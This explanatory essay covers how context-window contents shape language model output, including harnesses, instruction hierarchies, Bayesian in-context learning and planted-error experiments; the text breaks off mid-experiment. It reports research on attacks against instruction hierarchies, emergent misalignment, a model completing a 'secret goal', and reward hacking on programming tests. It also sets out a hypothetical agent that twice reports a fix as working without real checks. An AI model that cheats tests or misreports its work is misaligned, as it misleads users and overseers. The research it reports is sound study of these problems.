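# Prompt context as conditioning evidence: how the contents of a context window shape language model output

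## What a context window contains and how a model uses it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its context window is all the text it can read when it produces its next word, up to a fixed maximum length. In an early chatbot, the window held a question and perhaps a few earlier ones. Today it may also hold a company's instructions, notes from last week, several source files, a page of error messages and the model's own earlier replies. Users type very little of this text, especially when the model is an agent, which works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until a task is done.

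All of this text affects what the model writes next. A line in the window can serve as evidence about the situation, an instruction, or a pattern that the model continues. Anyone who wants to repair a bad session needs to know which, because a misleading fact has to be corrected, an instruction countermanded, and a pattern broken.

### One token at a time

Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces every token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each entry in the vocabulary as the next token:

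$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

The software picks one token from this distribution and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model computes a new distribution from the longer sequence. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked at each step. Conditioning means producing output from a distribution that depends on the text already present, written p(output | context). Each token the model generates becomes part of the context, so a wrong guess in the first sentence of a reply is part of the input for the second.

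The probabilities come from training, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, briefly describes. In pre-training, a model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. Doing this well requires skills such as long multiplication, which a model needs to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 accurately. A model at this stage can already serve as a crude assistant. Someone writes a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", stops where the Assistant is due to speak, and lets the model complete the turn. One such prompt from 2021 opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant was helpful, which made helpful replies the most likely continuation without any change to the model. Developers now add a second phase, post-training, which adjusts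 the model so that the Assistant's replies are closer to what they want, but each reply is still a completion of the Assistant's turn.

A model stores what it learns in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn a context into probabilities. The weights stay fixed during an ordinary session, so if a user corrects the model and it behaves better an hour later, the correction is still in the window and the model is conditioning on it. Researchers call this in-context learning.

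*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, sends the whole conversation again with every request, so the server does not need to store anything about the session between requests. The server can save work by reusing computation from an earlier request, but only when the new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, and this reuse gives the model no additional information.

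### What fills the window

The software around the model is the harness. It assembles the context, runs the tool calls that the model requests and returns the results. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a short session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which a user asks for a fix to a login bug. The token counts are representative figures from a simulation. Some of the items:

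| Item | Author | Tokens | What the user sees of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Anthropic | 4,200 | nothing |
| Notes from earlier sessions | the model | 680 | nothing |
| Project instruction file | the team | 1,800 | nothing |
| The request | the user | 45 | everything |
| Main source file | the programmers | 2,400 | one line |
| Analysis of the bug | the model | 800 | everything |
| Test output | the test program | 1,200 | one line |

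Including a few smaller items, the context holds about 7,850 tokens before the user types anything. By the end of the first task it holds close to 19,700, of which the user wrote 45 and about a third are source code. The instruction file is a project file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that a coding agent loads at the start of every session. Developers use it to record build commands and conventions. According to Anthropic, current Claude models accept a million tokens, which leaves plenty of room for more.

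Codex assembles its prompt in a similar way. A system message comes first, followed by tool descriptions and general instructions for the model. The harness then adds a message about file permissions, any developer instructions, the contents of the instruction files (the more specific ones later), and a note of the current folder. The user's request comes last. The model then either answers or outputs a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for a single request.

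Codex generally adds to the prompt rather than rewriting it. Bolin explains that if the user changes the permissions partway through, the harness appends a new permissions message and leaves the old one in place, because editing earlier text would prevent the reuse of computation. A long context can therefore contain two conflicting accounts of the same thing, and the model has to use their order to determine which is current.

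Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Many systems drop this reasoning from later turns, but Codex includes it in the next request in encrypted form, so the model can use it even though the user cannot read it.

When the window gets too full, the harness replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. In Claude Code, the summary records the user's requests, the errors and the pending work, but omits the full tool outputs. The harness then rereads up to five recently modified files and reloads the project's main instruction file. That file therefore remains in the context word for word after every compaction, while a tool result that contradicted it may survive only as a phrase in a summary. Codex's summary also includes an encrypted item, so people cannot inspect everything the model carries over.

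A harness can also keep text from entering the window. In Anthropic's example, a second agent with its own window reads 6,100 tokens of source files and returns a 420-token result.

### Roles and the instruction hierarchy

Each message in the prompt has a role, which labels its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages are the model's output, and tool messages are the output of programs.

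The application sets these labels, and they are only a rough guide to who wrote what. Codex sends the instruction file and a note of the current folder as user messages, though the user may have typed neither. Developers can also insert assistant messages that the model never produced, which is useful in experiments. The model can distinguish these from its real turns only by clues in the wording, because the text is its only record of the conversation.

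Roles matter most when instructions collide. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow a fixed ranking, the instruction hierarchy, which gives system and user messages priority over text that tools return. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the current OpenAI version as system ≻ developer ≻ user ≻ tool and state the rule exactly. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible replies and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the set of replies that would satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counting from the top. Then

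$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this is not empty,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for a reply in French. The model can reply in French without revealing the PIN, so both instructions apply. If the user asks for the PIN, no reply can satisfy both instructions, and the system message takes priority.

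The formula describes what developers want, but training only partly achieves it. Guo and colleagues had an attacking model write messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, break a higher-ranking instruction. A short program graded each reply, and reinforcement learning rewarded replies that still followed that instruction. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, but on a test of conflicts between system and developer messages it stayed at 86%. Models therefore usually follow the ranking, but how reliably they do so depends on which sources conflict.

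OpenAI's Model Spec also gives assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text no authority unless an instruction grants it, as when a user asks the model to follow the steps on a particular page. A later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

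The ranking does not depend on whether a line is true or recent. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that existing methods assign privilege by role labels fixed in training, so a sentence's rank depends on the type of message that contains it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) traces where coding agents place a project's instructions and code. Claude Code puts the instruction file in a user message, under a preamble telling the model that it must follow the instructions exactly. Codex also uses a user message, with a plainer wrapper. The project's code enters the context only when the agent opens a file, and it arrives as tool output, which ranks lowest.

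### Informing, commanding and setting a pattern

A piece of context is informative when it changes what a sensible reader would believe about the world, the task or the people involved. The instruction hierarchy has little bearing on this because it covers only instructions. A test report that lists three failures contains no instructions and has no authority, yet it may well be the most reliable text in the window. OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a new subsection on this use of context. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. Users can convey their intentions without an explicit instruction. In the 2025 version of the Spec, for example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has set aside the default against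 swearing. Some theorists go further and treat all use of context as Bayesian inference about what produced the text.

Text works as a command when the model follows it because of its position in the context, regardless of its value as evidence. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a training method that makes this distinction explicit by teaching models to treat the higher-ranking message as a function and the lower-ranking one as its data. If the higher-ranking message asks for a translation and the lower-ranking one contains an order, the model should translate the order without following it.

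A model that has learned to continue documents will also tend to continue the patterns in its context window, including the format, the tone and perhaps the mistakes. Marks and colleagues began a reply on behalf of Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, the stock goal of dangerous AIs in thought experiments. Nobody had told the model to say this, and the researchers find it very implausible that training had instilled such a goal. One example cannot settle whether the model was copying a pattern or inferring what sort of character would start a sentence that way, and much of the research does not clearly distinguish the two.

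Many lines do more than one of these things. Xu and Wu give the example of a file that tells agents to use print() for progress messages. The wording is a command, yet the line records how the code looked on the day someone wrote it. When the team switches to a logging library, the description becomes false and the command keeps its full rank. (The agents in their experiment mostly obeyed it.)

A line in the context window can act as a command, as information, or as a pattern. All three functions work through the same next-token distribution, so a researcher can't look them up as separate parts of the model, but they lead to different predictions. If the line acts as a command, moving the same words from a user message to a tool result should weaken its effect. If it acts as information, its effect should weaken when the model has good evidence that it is false. If it acts as a pattern, its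 effect might survive both changes and weaken only when the form of the text changes.

### A session that has gone wrong

Suppose a team's billing program sends some customers two invoices for one order. The project's AGENTS.md contains the line "Put new tests in tests/unit and run that folder before you finish." The team moved its real tests to a folder called checks months ago but forgot to update the file. The few old tests left in tests/unit pass, but they have nothing to do with invoices. The line is a stale instruction, because it was correct when written but has been wrong since the move, and it is still in the context.

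A user has asked a coding agent to stop a program from sending duplicate invoices. The agent has twice edited the function that resends failed invoices, run the old tests, and said the problem was solved. Now the user writes: "STILL sending two. That's twice you've told me it's fixed. Do you even run this?"

A contractor who received this log and knew nothing else would learn from the line in AGENTS.md that someone on the team wants tests run, and that the tests were at some point in tests/unit. Such lines are usually true when people write them, so tests/unit is a reasonable first guess, and listing the project's folders would be enough to correct it. A sensible contractor would then still run the tests but disregard the location given in the line. For the model, the two sources have unequal standing because the line arrives in a user message and the listing as tool output. If the model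 treats the line purely as a command, it will put the next test in tests/unit too, where nobody will run it.

The failed fixes are probably the best clue in the log. Two edits to the resend function left the symptom unchanged, so the cause is likely to be somewhere else. The edits also show that their author announces success after checking the wrong thing. This would hardly matter to a contractor taking over the work, but the model is about to write that same author's next turn. Assistant messages have no authority as instructions, but the two attempts might still influence the model strongly as a pattern. Both consist of a diagnosis, a small edit to the resend function and a cheerful summary, and a third round would be an easy continuation. If the model copies the pattern, it will edit the resend function again, even though the failures are evidence that it should look elsewhere.

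The angry message contains one fact, that the duplicates have not stopped, and it repeats the request. It also suggests that the user no longer trusts summaries and would rather see a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. The capital letters show how impatient the user is but don't help locate the bug, so the contractor would look in the same places if the complaint were polite.

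## Theory: the prompt as evidence about what produced it

The contractor who read the billing log inferred the people and events behind the text. Some theorists hold that language models do much the same with every prompt, and that they learned to do it because next-token prediction rewards it. If a document opens with two sentences about a physicist's childhood, the third will depend on whether it is an encyclopedia entry, an obituary or the start of a novel, which the document may never state. A model that can infer the type of document from small clues will predict the rest better.

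### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, built a mathematical theory on this idea. They call whatever holds a document together its concept. In short biographies, for instance, the concept makes a nationality follow a name and an occupation follow the nationality. The model never sees the concept, so its best prediction is an average over all the concepts it knows:

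$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concept}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

(The original has an integral, which also covers concepts that vary continuously.) The first term is what the model would predict given the concept. The second is a weight, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to $p(\text{prompt} \mid \text{concept})\,p(\text{concept})$, or how well the concept accounts for the prompt times how common the concept was beforehand (its prior). If the prompt fits one concept far better than the rest, that concept gets nearly all the weight, and the model behaves as if the task had been specified.

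This would explain something odd about in-context learning. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 finds "Polish" the most likely next word. Nobody trained it on lists like that, and in ordinary prose the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is very unlikely. Xie and colleagues proved that the examples can identify the right concept $\theta^*$ anyway, as long as every wrong concept $\theta$ meets the condition

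$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens in each example. The left side adds up, token by token, how far a wrong concept's predictions differ from the right one's, and the right side bounds the noise from the unnatural joins between examples. If the left side is larger, the weight on the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Longer examples help because the question's tokens, as well as the answer's, carry evidence about the concept.

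The proof assumes that each concept is a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. It also assumes that the language model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that this distribution includes the right concept. None of these conditions holds exactly for real English, so Xie and colleagues also built GINC, a small artificial language they fully controlled. It had 5 concepts and 1,000 training documents, or about 10 million tokens. Small models trained on it learned from examples in the prompt, and they did better with more examples (up to 64) and with longer ones.

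They then removed parts of the set-up. With a single concept in the training data, extra examples in the prompt made no difference. They also made no difference after training on random sequences that contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, so variety alone is not enough. The models failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training. In this toy world, a prompt can pick out a concept the model learned in training but cannot teach it a new one. The models were also inconsistent, since reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%.

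### What a mistake implies about the writer

The same arithmetic applies if the hidden thing is the writer instead of the type of document. Suppose there are only two kinds of writer, careful ones who get 2% of steps wrong and careless ones who get 30% wrong, and that before reading anything the model gives a 5% chance to careless. If $q$ is the current probability that the writer is careless, the chance that the next step is wrong is

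$$0.02\,(1-q) + 0.30\,q$$

Each error multiplies the odds that the writer is careless by 15 (0.30 divided by 0.02), and each correct step multiplies them by about 0.71 (0.70 divided by 0.98).

| What the context shows | Probability of a careless writer | Chance that the next step is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 3.4% |
| One error | 44.1% | 14.4% |
| Two errors | 92.2% | 27.8% |
| Three errors | 99.4% | 29.8% |
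| One error, then ten correct steps | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The numbers are invented, but the overall pattern doesn't depend much on them. The first two errors cause most of the rise in the predicted chance of another error. A third adds little, because the prediction can't go above the careless writer's own rate. Recovery is slow, since it takes about eight correct steps to cancel one error. After three errors in a row and then ten correct steps, the chance of another error is still 26%.

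This gives one possible reason for self-conditioning, the tendency of a model continuing its own transcript to make more errors when the context contains its own earlier errors. An apology that promises more care doesn't change the odds that the writer is careless if careless writers make such promises about as often as careful ones. A correct step helps only if the context shows that it was correct. Deleting the failed attempts would return the prediction to 3.4%, but it would also remove any information they gave about the problem.

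However, the inference depends on which kinds of writer are among the model's candidates. Many forum threads begin with two failed fixes and end with a working one. If the candidates include a third kind of writer, who fails, studies the failure and then gets it right, a failed attempt followed by a good diagnosis could make success more likely. Bayes' rule describes how to shift belief among the candidates, but only experiments can show which candidates a real model has learned.

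### From concepts to characters

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models do make inferences about writers in roughly this way. (An agent here is anyone with beliefs and goals, not a program that calls tools.) Training text comes with no record of what its writers wanted or believed, but a model can still infer properties of a passage's likely author, and those properties then shape what the model writes next.

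A language model can infer what a sender intends without acting on it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) tested whether models register whether a sender wants something recognised or evaluated. A simple classifier could read the answer from the internal states of all six models tested, but three of them did not act on it by default. A reply that misses the sender's intention may therefore come from a model whose internal states represented it correctly.

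The essay *Simulators*, published in September 2022 by a writer known as Janus, offered a more sweeping version of the idea. The blog Astral Codex Ten contrasts it with the older literature on AI safety, which had long compared three designs: agents that pursue a goal on their own, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that GPT models fit none of these designs and are closer to a set of physical laws. The laws of physics have no goals, yet they govern both a hungry wolf and a falling rock. In the same way, a language model can continue the words of a saint or a swindler, depending on the starting conditions set by the prompt.

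Marks and colleagues draw on Andreas and Janus for their persona selection model. A persona is a character, with traits and habits, that a model has learned to simulate. The model learns a huge number of personas in pre-training, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict how a training example will affect the model, they suggest asking what sort of character would give the example's reply to its request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

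This accounts for some strange results. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests have also expressed a wish to harm people, a finding called emergent misalignment. Models trained to use archaic names for birds have also stated that the United States has 38 states. Both results make sense as inferences about the writer rather than lessons about code or birds, since someone who secretly adds security holes is probably malicious, and someone who uses those bird names is probably writing in the nineteenth century.

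### Inoculation prompting

If training on insecure code harms a model because of what the code implies about its author, a different prompt should be able to remove that implication. Suppose a malicious programmer leaves a security hole in half of all programs and an honest one in 1%. The malicious programmer is 50 times as likely to leave a hole, so finding one is strong evidence of malice. But if the user asks for a hole, perhaps to teach a class, both programmers will supply one, and the code reveals almost nothing about which of them wrote it. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in the school play. Praise for the performance teaches the child to act, not to bully as praise for real bullying would.

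Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this in four settings. For example, to stop a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, they changed the training prompts to ask for code that works only on the test cases provided. The model learned much less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the skill the data was meant to teach. The best inoculation prompts were those that drew out the bad behaviour most strongly before training. That fits the calculation above, because behaviour that a prompt makes almost certain is weak evidence about character.

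The protection has gaps. Tan and colleagues (2025) found that training on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced misalignment in standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and tested the inoculated models under a range of system prompts. They misbehaved under several, including a harmless one. The training seems to have linked bad behaviour to certain prompts without making clear which ones. A Bayesian can explain this after the fact, since the training data never showed where the boundary lay, but a developer could not have used the theory to predict which harmless prompt to worry about.

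All of this concerns training, where the weights change. Applying it to a single session is an extrapolation, but the theory implies fairly clearly that a wrong answer should do less harm when the context labels it as a deliberate bad example than when it is left unexplained.

### How belief builds up with examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the account into a formula that they could fit to real models. They filled the context with up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each with the answer a particular persona would give. The personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who thinks life has no meaning. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in character. In some runs they also steered the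 model, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations to push it towards or away from the persona. Their formula for the log odds that the model assigns to the persona is

$$\log o(c \mid x) = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

$N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the strength of the steering. The constant $b$ is the prior log odds, which are strongly negative for a psychopath, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted to the data. A positive $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. Every error in the careless-writer example added the same amount to the log odds, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$.

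A steady rise in log odds can look like a sudden change in behaviour. Take made-up values of $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, with no steering. After 4 examples the model answers in character 2% of the time, and after 16 examples 12%. At 36 it reaches 50%, and at 64 it is up to 88%. Someone who tested only short prompts would conclude that the model resists the persona. The crossover comes at

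$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

and steering moves it. An extra push of 2 on the log odds would bring it down from 36 examples to 16.

The formula fits well. On data held out from the fitting, its predictions correlated with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.98, averaged over five personas, and its predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. It also worked on a task with scrambled sentiment labels, where the model had to learn new meanings for "positive" and "negative". This fit is only limited support for the theory, because many processes produce an S-shaped curve and a formula with adjustable constants can match most of them. The discount $\alpha$ was also included to match earlier measurements, and exact updating on independent examples would not need it. The better evidence is that the effects of examples and steering add up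 in log odds, which the theory predicted and which could easily have been false. Bigelow and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, fitted averages rather than single answers, and considered only two possibilities at a time, the persona or its absence. In at least one other small model, steering had no clear effect.

### Random and reversed labels

A few months after Xie and colleagues published the theory, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported an awkward result for it in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave 12 models sets of 16 worked examples and replaced the correct answers with random ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points and mostly stayed well above the models' scores with no examples, even though glowing reviews marked "negative" half the time should suggest that the labels mean nothing. Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the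 example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself.

A Stanford AI Lab post that draws on both papers responds that random labels remove only one source of evidence. The topic of the inputs, the set of possible labels and the layout all still point to sentiment classification, which the model knows from pre-training. Once it has recognised the task, it can use its knowledge of which reviews are positive. This explanation is reasonable but a little convenient, since the theory could have explained the opposite result, random labels ruining performance, just as well.

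Reversed labels make a harder test, because the examples then consistently support a rule that contradicts the labels' ordinary meaning. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped all the labels in the examples but scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. Small models' scores mostly changed little. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means its answers largely followed the reversed labels. The largest version of Google's PaLM fell to 31%, but none of the versions trained to follow instructions went below chance. That training seems to have strengthened the ordinary meaning of the labels more than it helped the models learn new ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained models on tasks with arbitrary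 symbols as labels, and on some datasets they could follow reversed labels again, although this training had included no reversed labels.

Later work makes the role of model size less clear. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models given reversed sentiment labels matched the reversed answer about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. (The paper also emphasizes a score of exactly zero on another measure, but that score was inevitable because the measure requires an answer to be both true and reversed, which is impossible with two labels.) *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) likewise found that models learned swapped yes and no answers poorly from examples in the prompt. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including some with under 2 billion parameters, could learn reversed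 labels on tasks about understanding a passage.

The results suggest that models weigh examples against prior knowledge. They also show that the weights vary with model size, training and task in ways that Bayes' rule alone doesn't predict.

### Order and drift

A more technical objection comes from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. They describe a trial of a headache drug with 100 patients, 50 of whom have reported so far. The company asks a language model to fill in the other 50, one at a time, and uses the result to decide whether to stop early. The order of the patients means nothing, so a Bayesian forecast for patient 51 must equal the forecast for patient 100:

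$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

This is the martingale property. Patients that the model invents contain no new information, so on average they must leave its forecast unchanged.

The two writers obey this rule. The chance of an error starts at 3.4%. It rises to 14.4% if the model generates a wrong step and falls to about 3.0% if it generates a correct one. The average of these two, weighted by how often each happens, is again 3.4%. In a long session, an exact Bayesian that generates its own steps and has no other information about them will have good runs and terrible runs, because errors cluster. But its average error rate will be the same at step 100 as at step 1. If the average climbs on steps of equal difficulty, something other than exact updating must be causing the increase.

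Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and a written list of patients with symptoms and diseases. On coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more flips after seeing 50, but their forecasts drifted far more often when they generated 100. All but one of the models clearly failed on the bell curve, and both GPT models tested on the list of patients also failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, though they concede that some drift is inevitable in any approximation. For example, a model with a 1% chance of slipping at each step has a 63% chance of slipping at least once in 100 steps.

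Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the violations and measure how much they worsen forecasts. They use a Bayesian reference to count the extra bits a model needs to encode each new observation because its forecast is off, and show that sensitivity to order adds a measurable amount to this excess. For two Qwen models that had seen 256 coin flips, the total excess was 0.020 and 0.011 bits per flip, compared with the one bit needed to encode a fair flip. A model can therefore break the rule and still forecast almost as well as one that obeys it.

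These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Chlon and colleagues scored predictions of the next observation after real data, which the models do well. Falck and colleagues found the worst problems when the models generated long continuations from their own output, as an agent does for much of a session. The order test matters less for such sessions because predictions there should depend on order, since a failed test followed by a fix means something different from a fix followed by a failed test.

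### Training for success

Everything so far treats the model as a predictor of text, but the models behind today's agents are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a reply for succeeding whether or not it is a likely continuation. So when the context contains two failed repairs, a model trained this way may not produce the third failure that pure text prediction would make likely.

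Marks and colleagues take the objection seriously. They think it goes too far to defend a pure prediction account by treating training itself as conditioning, in which each rewarded reply is more evidence about the Assistant and the model still predicts what that character would say. They describe an experiment that counts against this defence, in which a user's message says that the Assistant will get a harmless dice problem if a coin lands heads and a request to plan the poisoning of a city's water if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to complete it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variations it consistently favoured whichever outcome led to the task it preferred, while the version from before post-training chose the two outcomes about equally often. Nothing in the message is evidence about how the coin landed,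 so post-training must have changed the model in some way other than giving it better evidence.

Marks and colleagues defend the persona account more modestly. They argue that reusing a character the model can already play is an easy way to satisfy the training, so training will tend to do that before it builds anything new. Few of a post-trained model's internal features seem to be new (under 1% in one measurement). As evidence against the account, they cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), who found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles appeared to gain abilities from scratch. Post-training grew a great deal during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that their account predicted behaviour any worse that year, but they accept that it might as training continues to grow.

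When the context contains failed attempts, the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model practised. If its training included many sessions that started badly and ended well, reward will have strengthened the behaviour that led to recovery, and an error in the context may then lead the model to check its work instead of making another error. If it mostly practised from clean starts, it may still act like a text predictor after a failure, when doing so is most harmful.

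### Copying

Models may just repeat what is in their context, a much simpler account that would explain much of the same behavior. Errors would then follow errors, and personas would take hold after enough examples, without the model inferring anything about anyone. Models do contain circuits that copy earlier sequences.

Chlon and colleagues compared language models with a crude form of copying that predicts each symbol from its frequency so far. After a single example, this method gives that symbol a probability of 100%. The language models assigned up to 68% to symbols that had not yet appeared, much as a Bayesian would, and with small samples they were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the frequencies. The two forecasts converge as the sample grows, so a long context cannot distinguish them. A circuit that copies whole patterns, such as a diagnosis followed by a small edit, would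 be harder to rule out than symbol counting.

Some in-context learning looks like neither copying nor choosing a known concept. The Stanford post describes how GPT-3 learned almost perfectly, from examples, a task that paired sports with animals and vegetables with sports, which is unlikely to occur in any training text. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, distinguish recognising a skill from learning one, and cite Raventós and colleagues (2023), who trained models to fit straight-line relationships. Models trained on a few relationships acted like a Bayesian choosing among them, while those trained on many could fit new ones. The Bayesian reply is that a concept may have parts, which can include copying and swapping, since many real documents repeat themselves. This reply preserves the theory but makes it hard to refute,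 because copying, the rival explanation, becomes one of its hypotheses.

Reasoning from evidence and copying can still lead to different outputs in some cases. If errors matter because of what they imply about the writer, mistakes in arithmetic should make later mistakes in spelling more likely, whereas copying should mostly reproduce mistakes of the same kind. Explaining where the errors came from should also affect a model that reasons from evidence more than one that copies. Suppose the user with the duplicate invoices opens a new session and pastes in the two failed edits to the resend function, with a note that a colleague who has since left wrote them. A model that reasons from evidence would treat the edits as evidence about the colleague, and they would still suggest that the bug is somewhere else. The note would have little effect on a model that copies, and its third attempt would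 probably be another small edit to the resend function.

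## Experiments that place wrong answers in the history

In 2021 Chen and colleagues at OpenAI described Codex, an early model trained on public code (OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent). When they showed Codex code with subtle bugs before a new programming problem, it wrote worse solutions than it was capable of. Telling it to write correct code didn't close the gap, and the gap was wider for larger models, as we would expect from a pure text predictor.

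That doesn't settle much about current models, which developers also train to succeed at tasks. Ordinary session logs don't settle it either, because a hard problem produces errors both early and late in a session, whether or not the early ones cause the later ones. To test for a causal effect, researchers run the same question with a clean context and again with wrong answers already in it, then compare the scores. Three recent studies did this, and their results conflict on whether the planted errors affect a model that reasons before it answers.

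### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, wanted a task that a model could fail only by making a mistake in execution. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99, and asked for the running total at each turn. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the model should answer 88 and then 57. The task needs no plan or outside knowledge, and turn 100 is about as hard as turn 2.

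They began with some arithmetic about long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets $H$ steps right in a row with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a target success rate $s$ and solving gives the horizon, the longest task the model can finish at that rate:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
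| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a reasoning model could add up within one turn and still be right 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the formula, these lengths correspond to 99.99% and 99.81% accuracy per word.

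The formula assumes that $p$ never changes, that steps fail independently and that any mistake is fatal. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, think arguments of this kind are far too gloomy about long texts. In their model only a small share of tokens, perhaps 5 to 10%, are decisions that can derail what follows. An output of $n$ tokens with $k$ such decisions is then correct with a probability of roughly

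$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ is the error rate on the important tokens and $e_{\text{non}}$ the much lower rate on the rest. If $k$ stops growing as the text gets longer, length stops mattering much. They put this together from other people's measurements and ran no experiment of their own, so it is better as an objection than as a forecast. In the running-total task nearly every step is a key decision, and there the formula turned out to be wrong in the other direction.

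With reasoning switched off, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first word right almost every time. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had slipped at least once in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it got about 95% of turns right. In fact accuracy started near 100% and fell as the conversation went on. (Sinha and colleagues scored each turn on whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so one early slip didn't automatically spoil every later turn.)

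The fall could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors accumulating in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier replies. When they corrected every reply, any remaining fall by turn 100 had to come from length. When they made a chosen share of the totals wrong and kept the length the same, any further fall had to come from the errors.

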